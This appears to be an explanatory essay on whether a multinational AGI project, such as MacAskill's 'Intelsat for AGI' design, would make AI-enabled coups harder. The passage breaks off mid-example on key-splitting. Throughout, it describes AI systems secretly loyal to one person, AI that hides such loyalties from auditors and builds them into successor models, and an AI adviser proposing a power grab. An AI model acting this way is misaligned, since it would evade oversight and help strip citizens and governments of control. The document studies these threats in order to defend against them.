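# Multinational AGI Projects as Protection Against AI-Enabled Coups

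## AI-enabled coups and joint AGI projects: what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost any work a person can do. Private companies lead the race to build it, governments could take over the work, and a few researchers have proposed that several governments build it together. One argument for a joint project is that if several governments share authority over the most powerful AI, a president, a general or a company executive should find it harder to use that AI to seize control of a state in a coup. Most of the work behind this argument comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Some of its researchers have examined how AI could help a small group take power, and others have examined what a multinational project should look like.

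### What counts as a joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill defines both AGI and a multinational project to build it in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Many people use the term for less capable systems. An AI that writes excellent software but cannot wire a house for less than an electrician charges would not be AGI under MacAskill's definition.

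An international AGI project, or joint project, is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. MacAskill has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first worldwide satellite communications network. One member would probably dominate. This host government would have most of the project's sites, staff and votes, and in most proposals it is the United States. The other members are the partner governments. Their formal power would depend largely on consent thresholds, the number of governments that must agree before a decision or technical step can go ahead.

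A treaty that only regulates AI differs from a joint project because nobody builds anything under it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body. Such a body might inspect the companies that build AGI, but it would have no AGI of its own. A joint project could well include regulation too. For example, MacAskill's draft treaty would bar members from training very large models outside the project without the project's approval.

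Allies who only buy access are not partners in this sense either. Under the same draft, countries that stay outside the project but respect its rules would get a share of the profits and cheap, restricted use of its AI over the internet, but influence over decisions would go to members. A buyer sends requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers, and the seller keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, but a buyer has neither.

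A UN-led project could build AGI and answer to many governments, so it would fit the bare definition of a joint AGI project. But Forethought's note treats it as a rival plan. MacAskill thinks a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible. He also thinks it would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

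News coverage from September to early December 2026 turned up no government that had proposed or begun a joint project to build AGI, apart from European plans for a "CERN for AI". Governments were cooperating on related work, such as computing and research. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reported that Canada was joining Europe's network of public supercomputers, and IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) described a plan to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to advanced computing. Some leaders also sought shared rules. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Britain intended to use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement. According to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), the heads of the two companies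 used a closed lunch with G7 leaders in June to propose a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but the lunch produced nothing binding. In October, Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reported that the White House had launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers, which involves no other government.

The research programme is also not very active. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes MacAskill's note, describes most of the material as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and says Forethought does not currently plan to take it further.

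### Why seizing a state has taken many people

There are two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops, or the threat of them, to replace a government abruptly. In an executive coup, an elected leader dismantles the checks on their own power, often under legal cover, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, discussed both in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His best example of a complete executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was, in most observers' view, an authoritarian state by 2020.

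An AI-enabled coup is the illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the fullest study of the danger. It covers slow executive coups as well as sudden military ones, in both democracies and autocracies.

Small groups have carried out coups without AI, but they succeeded because many others stood aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fire on each other, so they side with whoever looks likely to win. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts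 them. If enough officers know that their colleagues still back the old government, the attempt fails.

Running the country then requires civil servants to carry out orders, police to enforce them, and workers to keep the economy going. Even a dictator relies on others, as Davidson and colleagues put it, and any of these people can refuse, leak or strike. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. In the United States, senior Justice Department officials resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon.

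AI could remove that dependence by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues roughly calculate how much work it could do. They use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 10²³ operations per second at realistic rates of use. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used each operation as well as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level workers. These would work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an average American, so they could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. The world employs about 20 million full-time researchers and developers.

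The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and the assumption of brain-like efficiency could be wrong. Still, even the lowest figure would give one company the equivalent of a quarter of the world's research workforce. Robots would have to improve greatly before AI could replace soldiers and manual workers in the same way, which Davidson and colleagues expect but do not take for granted.

They also define dangerous AI more narrowly than AGI, as AI that beats the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. A project could therefore have AI good enough to help with a coup before it had AGI as MacAskill defines it.

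### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Whether a large AI workforce threatens a government depends on whom the AI obeys and who can use it. Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors on this basis.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one leader or a small group. For example, an army under pressure from a rival power might rush to buy robots to replace human soldiers. If the manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots will in some situations carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson and colleagues do not think this will happen automatically, because they expect heavy scrutiny of military AI. But a commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want obedient weapons, and scrutiny tends to weaken in a crisis. Davidson told AXRP that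 a robot army loyal to the president would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but that its text might permit one.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. For example, a chief executive might tell the company's AI researchers, which are themselves AI systems, to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually an army would buy weapons that had it. Someone creates a secret loyalty on purpose, whereas the more familiar worry is that an AI will develop bad goals by accident.

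In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues called the deception basic and easy to discover. They expected secret loyalties to become easier to hide once AI did most AI research, because fewer people would be watching and outside auditors might have only weaker AI to check with. They also thought detection methods would improve, and did not claim to know whether those methods would keep up.

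Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. For example, a government might restrict its best hacking system to the president and a handful of officials on security grounds. The president's opponents would then have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. An intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, could widen this gap within months by putting the leading project far ahead of its rivals.

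These dangers reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, or have it hide a system's loyalty so well that auditors miss it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought that singular loyalty across the armed forces could be enough for an executive coup, even without brilliant strategic advice, but was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems already in place.

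### Routes to a coup, and who might take them

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which a seizure could happen.

- Through flawed military command: the armed forces deploy autonomous weapons that give too much weight to one person's orders, and that person orders a coup.
- Through secretly loyal weapons, which pass the army's tests and behave normally until their real master, perhaps someone outside the chain of command, gives the word.
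- By hacking. A group with much better cyber capabilities than anyone else takes over some military systems and disables others. If AI from a single project designed most of them, they may share the same flaws.
- By a secret build-up of force, in which AI designs weapons and robots manufacture them, with no human workforce to notice or talk. In one of the report's scenarios, a company facing a government break-up has its robots make an army of tiny drones.
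- By executive coup: a head of state uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy, and replaces officials who might object with AI that will not.

Flawed command, secretly loyal weapons and hacking all require the armed forces to be using autonomous weapons already. The people attempting the coup would not need to control every weapon. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a tenth might be enough if the rest were built to stay out of a constitutional crisis. A secret build-up needs factories but no help from the existing army, and an executive coup could make considerable progress without any weapons.

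A company executive, the head of a government AI project, a head of state or a military officer could attempt an AI-enabled coup, and each would start with different advantages. A company executive already has the AI but has no lawful claim on an army's obedience. The executive must therefore keep any loyalty built into the AI secret, perhaps for years, while contractors and military security staff look for such tampering. Davidson also doubts that one company's AI could easily gain control of a modern military, with its hundreds of different systems. A head of state can publicly demand obedient AI and call it proper, but must first get the AI from whoever builds it.

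Military officers already command troops and may have clearance to use the best cyber tools. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a few officers hack the AI system that advises the whole army and have it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. The hacked system serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it can send each listener a different message. The head of a government AI project comes closest to combining the other positions, because tight state control of AI development would in effect turn some senior officials into AI executives. A joint project would also have a head. Davidson and colleagues think it more plausible that people in these positions would first seek a moderate amount of power and then find they could take more than that they would plan to seize power from the start.

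Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson told AXRP that "if I had to pluck a number", it would be 10%, and immediately called the figure "very made up". Davidson reasoned loosely from a couple of uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the scheme then working, with perhaps a 40% chance each, which gives 16% when multiplied. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the president and the two chances might add up. The question also had no time limit. The estimate is evidence that one of the people who have studied the subject most closely takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough to support much more.

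## The argument that shared authority makes a seizure harder

### How the claim developed

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an early proposal for a joint AGI project, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They wanted to keep AI under human control, prevent malicious people from misusing it, and share its benefits among all member countries. The proposal was not about coups. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds that the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but its subject is human extinction.

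Some of the consortium's rules could help someone plotting a coup. Scientists would work in separate compartments and face prison for breaking their secrecy agreements, and nobody outside could legally build a comparable system. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted these rules to prevent theft and leaks, but they would also leave few people able to notice if the facility's director misused its AI, and those few would risk prison by telling anyone.

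In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered merging the West's AI developers into a single project close to the US government. They tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and they counted the risk of a coup among their reasons. A project without competitors has no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could more easily keep them to themselves. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose a secret loyalty in its systems, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

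Hadshar and Davidson considered safeguards such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or barring the project by law from political lobbying. They thought these would be weaker than competition, because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to its rivals, whereas a project without rivals can drop a safeguard whenever its leaders like. They had seen no plan that came close to solving this, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. None of the safeguards they listed involved a foreign government.

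Davidson and colleagues discussed the role of foreign governments in a few lines of a long report in April 2025. They suggested that countries could share decisions about AI by treaty, as the United States, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons under the Quebec Agreement, or could make sure that several countries have advanced AI and a role in the chip supply chain. If a government did centralise AI development, they wanted legislatures, courts and "ideally" allied nations to oversee the project. They also thought foreign governments should be among those with access to strategic AI abilities that were too dangerous to release to the public. Most of their other advice on spreading power concerns domestic bodies such as company boards, auditors and Congress, and they do not explain how an ally would stop a coup in Washington.

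Davidson went a little further the same month on the 80,000 Hours podcast, welcoming Britain's plans to build its own computing clusters and models. Davidson called such plans an insurance policy, because a small group that seized the United States would find it harder to dominate countries with their own chips and AI. For the same reason, Davidson wanted any multinational project to store its model weights in several countries, so that the United States could not seize them and cut everyone else off. These measures would mainly limit the damage from a coup that had already succeeded.

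When Wiblin raised the idea of a single international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, Davidson said the risk of a power grab counted against it, because every capable AI might then share the same secret loyalty, including the AIs used to check for it. Two separate developers could use their AIs to check each other's. But Davidson allowed that separate teams within one project might train their systems independently and check each other.

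In January 2026, William MacAskill made protection against dictatorship a main reason for a joint AGI project, in two notes from research he does not plan to continue. The first, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers the possibility that the first AGI project gets so far ahead that it effectively becomes a world government. It would then matter enormously that the project did not turn into an autocracy. MacAskill thinks that giving several governments real control would reduce this risk considerably. The plainest statement of the argument is his half-sentence explanation that "even if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose this".

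In the second note, published by Forethought, MacAskill sets out a design for a joint project. He writes that most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies should be less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member will fear that the others might disempower it, and so will insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

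Davidson and MacAskill disagree less than it seems, because they compare a joint project with different alternatives. Davidson compares it with two or three independent developers. MacAskill mostly compares it with a project run by the US government alone, and when he compares it with well-regulated private companies, he too lists concentration of power as a drawback of the joint project. Support for a joint project is qualified even within Forethought's series. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a historical study, does not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

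### The six premises

MacAskill leaves most of the reasoning unstated. The full argument needs six premises.

1. An AI-enabled coup needs control of the leading AI that other people cannot check.
2. In a joint project, a plotter can get that control only with the consent of several governments or by evading them.
3. Enough of those governments would refuse.
4. They would recognise the attempt for what it was.
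5. They would act in time.
6. Their means of stopping it would still work.

If all six are true, the partner governments stop the coup. The plotter needs their consent, and they refuse if asked. If the plotter goes ahead without consent, whether or not they asked for it first, the governments notice, object and still have a working way to stop the attempt.

Any one of the six premises could fail while the others hold, and the joint project would then give no protection. Premise 1 would fail if a president bought robot soldiers from an ordinary defence contractor, and the soldiers were trained to obey the president and used AI a generation behind the best. The partners' control over the leading model would be irrelevant. This could well happen if, as Davidson suspects, loyal armed forces alone could be enough for an executive coup.

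Premise 2 would fail if the treaty let every member run its own copy of the model for national defence. The president would then lawfully control the leading AI without having to get the other members' consent or evade them. MacAskill's design has a milder version of this problem. According to Forethought's series overview, partner governments would have real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. This should make the project easier to set up and less bureaucratic, but the argument then works only if those few shared decisions cover what a plotter needs.

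The other four failures are easier to picture. A president might persuade enough allied leaders that an emergency justifies extraordinary powers, or buy their agreement with a share of the profits. Partner inspectors might review thousands of changes to a model and miss the one that matters. They might find it, but the coup could be over days before their ministers can meet. Or the ministers might order a shutdown in time, but soldiers might already have occupied the data centres and disconnected the switch.

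In any of these cases the coup could still fail for other reasons, such as judges resisting it or soldiers refusing to join, but the joint project would not have caused the failure.

An argument that needs six premises to be true is weaker than it looks when each premise seems likely. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each it falls to 26%, and a 90% chance overall would require each premise to be more than 98% likely. Nobody has estimated the real figures. A safeguard that stopped half of all attempts would still be very valuable, and strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. For example, partners who recognise an attempt six months early do not need to act quickly.

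### Two conclusions that can come apart

The argument can support either the conclusion that nobody seizes power inside the host country or the conclusion that no single country's ruler comes to dominate the others. A Canadian might care most about the second, but an American has good reason to care about the first.

In his design note for Forethought, MacAskill wants no single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because that would reduce the risk of world dictatorship. This concerns countries dominating each other. Shortly afterwards he writes of preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, which concerns that country's own politics. When he says a joint project would carry a lower risk of "an AI-enabled dictatorship" than a US-only one, he could mean either.

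The two conclusions are the same in the scenario that worries MacAskill most, where the first AGI project becomes a world government and whoever controls it rules both the host country and everyone else. But if AI progress is slower, or several countries keep up, a joint project could protect the partners without protecting the host country's own citizens.

Suppose the United States and eight allies build AGI together, and each keeps a full copy of the model weights and enough chips to run it. A US president uses the American copy to flood the country with propaganda and pick out opponents for prosecution, then wins a rigged election and closes Congress. Americans have lost their democracy, although the allies remain independent because they can use their own AI to defend their networks and keep their armies up to date.

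Davidson proposes storing the weights in several countries, which would protect allies if the United States cut them off. But if Washington also has a copy, nothing in the arrangement stops a president from using it to seize power at home. MacAskill would instead encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This could do more to prevent a coup in the United States, at least until the members decrypt the weights for use. However, if the United States did get hold of the whole model, the allies would have no working copy of their own.

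One country could also dominate the rest without anyone carrying out a coup. The United States, for example, could keep its free elections and independent courts but take over the project and use AGI to bully its former partners.

Davidson and colleagues warn that if one country gains an extreme lead in AI, people who seize power there could go on to control the rest of the world. Partner governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent a coup in the United States. But an ally that is better able to protect itself, for example because it has its own copy of the model, has less to fear from an American dictator and so less reason to risk a confrontation.

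Some proposals aim only at the second conclusion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a joint project among "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that risk falling behind because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Its stated aims include protecting these countries' sovereignty, national security and democratic values. Such a project could help them resist the US government, but it would give them no say over how that government came to power.

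Neither conclusion deals much with countries outside the project. In *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, MacAskill points out that other countries might restrain a US-only project by threatening war or by withholding equipment for making chips. A joint project would be harder to restrain in this way because it would be more powerful, its members could together cover the whole chip supply chain, and fewer rivals would remain outside. Some countries would give up this leverage in exchange for votes in the project, so they would be better protected only if the votes protected them more than the leverage would have.

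### Adding partner governments to the Reeves scenario

Davidson and colleagues illustrate their fears with a fictional scientist, Dr Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government gathers all its most advanced AI development into Project Prometheus and puts Reeves in charge. By the end, he has surrounded the White House with combat robots and declared himself head of state. Foreign governments appear in the story only as the other side in a conflict. If eight allies had joined Prometheus, with inspectors on site and votes on its main decisions, they could have interrupted him at the points shown in the table.

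| What happens in the scenario | What partner governments could do | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| The US government gives Reeves very broad authority. | Refuse to join unless a board with their own representatives can overrule and dismiss him. | The United States may insist on one strong leader for the sake of speed. |
| Reeves replaces human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | Insist that people from several countries stay in charge of each stage of development. | Reeves can argue, perhaps correctly, that human teams slow the project down. |
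| Reeves alone has access to an AI adviser, which suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | Demand access to the same adviser and to records of how he uses it. | Restricting a powerful model looks like good security. |
| Reeves orders his AI workforce to build the loyalty into every new system. | Review the code and training data, and hold up the next model until the review is complete. | The AI hiding the loyalty may be more capable than the people and AI looking for it. |
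| The new systems pass rigorous security tests. | Have a separate team, with AI it trained itself, repeat the tests. | If every team uses Prometheus AI, the testing systems may be loyal to Reeves too. |
| The US military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks loyal to Reeves. | Vote against letting weapons makers use the models. | The treaty may leave American arms purchases to the United States. |
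| The President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves sends in the robots. | Shut down any project computers that the robots rely on. | The robots may not need them. |

The partners' best chances come at the beginning. Their own people would easily see an appointment, a mass replacement of staff or a restriction on access. But none of these looks like a coup, because nobody is planning one yet. Reeves gets the idea from his AI adviser and acts on it because he fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. The partners would therefore have to object to ordinary management decisions because of what they might lead to years later. Reeves's later order to build in the loyalty is clearly objectionable, but it is hidden. By the time the robots reach the White House, everyone can see what is happening, but it is probably too late to stop it.

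Even then, an allied government that feared war might be slow to help the President. Reeves moves against a president who is trying to escalate a foreign conflict, and he promises a "more rational governance structure".

Congress could make most of the same demands as the partner governments, but neither Reeves nor the President can appoint or dismiss a foreign government, which is an advantage. Davidson and colleagues expect safeguards to last longer when a leader alone cannot remove them, especially if removing them would hurt other powerful people. This only partly answers Hadshar and Davidson's question about what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks, because a host country with most of the staff and computers might ignore its allies too.

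The partners would also add a danger missing from the original story. Allied armies might well buy weapons designed with Prometheus AI, in which case Reeves's hidden loyalty would spread to their forces. Davidson and colleagues describe a central project as a single point of failure, since a government and its military would depend on one provider for all their AI. In a joint project, nine governments might share that point of failure. This strengthens the case for Davidson's suggestion of separate teams within one project, perhaps with one in a partner country.

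If the partners had only been able to vote on when to deploy a model, they would probably not have stopped Reeves, because his system would have passed every test and they would have had no reason to vote against it. If they had also had a say in appointments, people on every team, and access to the same AI that Reeves used, he would have found it much harder to work unobserved and might never have started.

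Under MacAskill's plan, the joint project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, so a company executive could start from much the same position as Reeves. But the executive would be easier to stop in some ways. An executive has less official authority than the head of a government project, and the host government, as a victim of the coup, would have strong reason to help the partners and could send police and troops. A company that gathers power legally would be harder to stop. In the drone-army scenario, for example, partner governments might have a say over the company's AI but would have none over its factories.

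A head of state would be much harder to stop. In the executive coup scenario, the leader centralises AI development under a new agency and takes exclusive personal access to its best systems. Partner governments could object to both. The leader then wins elections through targeted influence campaigns, prosecutes opponents selectively and stages an apparently foreign cyberattack to claim emergency powers. Elections and prosecutions are domestic matters, and allies might well offer support after the cyberattack. The leader would also command the forces around most of the project's data centres. MacAskill proposes shut-off switches and divided weights as protection against the United States, but his example is the United States taking over the data centres after creating AGI. A president who stayed within the treaty while dismantling democracy at home might never give the partners a reason to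 use these safeguards.

### Why an imperfect obstacle might still deter

A determined plotter could probably get past many of these obstacles, but the obstacles may still stop less determined people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that many people would seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance. They imagine a leader who considers a coup only after a superintelligent model with no safety restrictions points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's goals, and offers a plan that makes any serious wrongdoing easy to deny. If nobody can use such a model alone, the leader may never think of a coup. Davidson and colleagues hope that removing easy chances like this could prevent most coup attempts, even if someone who tried hard enough could remove the safeguards.

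Obstacles could also divert people who gather power gradually, with no coup in mind. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader may choose a different step if the next one means lying to people who might find out, and so never form the intention to seize power. Reeves fits this description fairly well. He accepts a job, makes his project more efficient and takes advice from his AI, and only then decides to make the AI secretly loyal.

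Suppose that ten people will at some point be able to attempt a coup, and that eight of them would try only if it were easy. If partner governments deter four of those eight and neither of the other two, they prevent four of the ten possible attempts without catching any plotters. These numbers are made up, and Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many potential plotters are opportunists. But on this view, a joint project could reduce the risk of a coup even if the six premises would not all hold against a determined attempt.

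Deterrence depends on what the plotter believes. A plotter relying on their own judgement might overestimate the partners and be deterred by inspectors who understand little of what they see, or by a shut-off switch that would not work. But a plotter with exclusive access to a highly capable AI strategist could ask it which obstacles were real.

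## How authority would be divided, and whether the division would hold

Whether a joint project could stop a plotter depends on details such as who votes on what, who holds the keys and which country hosts the computers. MacAskill's design note for Forethought gives enough of these details to check. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but hopes that a concrete plan will be easier to criticise.

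### The design

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes because advanced chip-making depends on them. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chip-making, to make China more likely to join. Any other country, including Taiwan and China, could join later by buying shares, as could large companies.

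The project would hire AI companies to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could own shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

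Two physical safeguards would back up the votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

### What the first Intelsat gave its partners

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint project to build and run communications satellites. The United States could have done this alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing its own satellite system would have undermined that, according to Forethought's history of the organisation. A private American company called COMSAT managed the system and paid other companies to build the satellites, which covered every continent by 1969.

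Each member's votes were proportional to its expected use of the system. The annex to the founding treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 of 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought's history puts the American share at 60.1%.

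The governing committee had to try for unanimity, and usually reached it. When it did not, a majority was enough, except on fourteen listed matters. On those matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. The United States, as the largest member, therefore needed votes from its partners, and the 12.15 votes of Britain and Canada together were not quite enough. The partners had only 39 votes among them, so they could pass nothing without the United States.

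For some of the fourteen matters, including budgets and launches needed to get the first system working, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The United States later accepted a much smaller role. A permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's control of management after a transition period. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then, it had lost business to cables and regional satellites, and the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest in it.

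This history is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology that it could develop alone. But it is weak evidence that shared control can stop a seizure of power, because nobody could have used Intelsat's satellites to take over a country, and armed forces had their own systems.

The timing of the satellite deal may not carry over to AGI either. American negotiators accepted less control later in exchange for more at the start, when everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought acknowledges in its history that this might make the United States less willing to accept the same trade. The partners would also have the least control under the temporary treaty, which would cover the arrival of AGI and possibly the five years after it.

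### Whether the United States could outvote everyone

Two thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of its eight partners to agree to a major decision, and any four partners could block it. The four chip-making countries could do this on their own, as could the four other Five Eyes countries.

Together the founders have 67% of the shares, barely more than the 66.7% required. If every share counts and no other country votes in favour, a single founder with more than a third of one percent of the shares could defeat a proposal. The United States could also seek the 14.7 percentage points it needs from countries other than the founders. If China had joined and bought shares, its votes would count as much as Britain's.

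However, companies might buy shares from the 23% that is open to newcomers, and those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries that keep to the rules would count, because some of those countries would not be members and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. The table shows how the United States' share of the vote changes depending on which shares count.

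| Shares left out of the total | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The 10% for countries that keep to the rules | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| The 23% open to newcomers | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | None |

MacAskill's draft treaty and footnotes leave unclear which total is used to calculate two thirds of the vote. If only the newcomers' 23 points are in doubt, the United States reaches two thirds only when at least 22 of them carry no vote, so other governments could prevent this by buying a little over one point. But the project would sell these shares in stages, and nobody would own them at the start. If unsold shares do not count, the United States would have two thirds of the votes from the first day.

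The requirement for six founders to agree would then be the only check on the United States, but MacAskill includes it only in his summary of the proposal. His draft treaty requires just two thirds of the votes, so a United States with 52 of the 77 votes could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably a slip in a rough draft, but it would be serious in a real treaty. Intelsat's old rule would avoid the problem because it required the votes for a decision to exceed the largest member's votes by a fixed margin, which that member could never achieve alone, however large its share.

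Even if every share counts, the United States could break the treaty and veto any attempt to enforce it. MacAskill lists enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, and no proposal can reach that threshold without the United States. The members could agree that a government accused of a breach has no vote on the matter. Without such a rule, the partners would have to rely on the switches, the keys and whatever pressure they could apply from outside the project.

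### Which decisions count as major

Partners' votes would matter only on major decisions, so their power would depend largely on which decisions count as major. In the draft treaty, these include which company develops AGI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to place on the goals and values the company trains into it. MacAskill's example of such a limit is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If the treaty included the founders' rule, a president who wanted the project to train an openly obedient model would need the consent of five other governments.

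The list offers less protection against exclusive access. It does not cover how the project's own staff may use a model before deployment, how the project divides its computing power, or who may work with the most capable systems. Unless the members added these decisions to the list, the United States could make them alone.

Suppose the project finishes training a model that is excellent at strategy and hacking. The partners vote against deploying it because it seems too dangerous. The American majority then keeps the model for internal research, gives it a third of the project's computers and limits access to twelve people. None of this clearly requires the partners' consent, although "deploy" might cover internal use if the treaty defined the word broadly. The partners' refusal to deploy the model would help a plotter among the twelve, because nobody outside that group would have a comparable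 model.

The partners would vote on when to deploy a model, but the draft does not mention which customers may have it or what they may use it for. One decision to deploy might therefore give hospitals, banks and the Pentagon access at the same time. The draft also does not specify who decides whether a disputed decision is major, and if a simple majority does, the United States controls the outcome.

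The proposal leaves some room to close these gaps. The list is open-ended, and the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets the safety measures that more capable models require, also needs two thirds of the votes. The partners could insist that this policy cover internal use. But if they could vote on each use of computing power, the project would lose much of the simplicity that Forethought hopes to gain by limiting their influence to a few decisions.

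Voting once on standing rules might work better. For example, a rule could bar any group smaller than fifty people from having sole use of a model, and any change to that rule could require the approval of six founders. The United States could still run the project day to day within that rule.

The first Intelsat also suggests that partners could ask for more control. Its fourteen special matters included the main categories of the budget, satellite launches, the committee's own rules of procedure and contracts worth more than $500,000. These gave the partners a fairly detailed financial say in how the manager ran the system. Intelsat's closest equivalent to allocating computing power was budgeting, and the partners in MacAskill's proposal would have less control over the allocation of computing power than Intelsat's partners had over budgets.

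### How governments can share a key

The vote works only if the losing side respects the result. Splitting the key to the model weights is supposed to make a refusal effective even if the United States ignores the vote. MacAskill suggests using a cryptographic method from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which divides a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing.

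Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7. They choose a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x, and each government receives the line's height at a different point. The height is 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2, and 19 at x = 3. The governments then destroy their record of the line.

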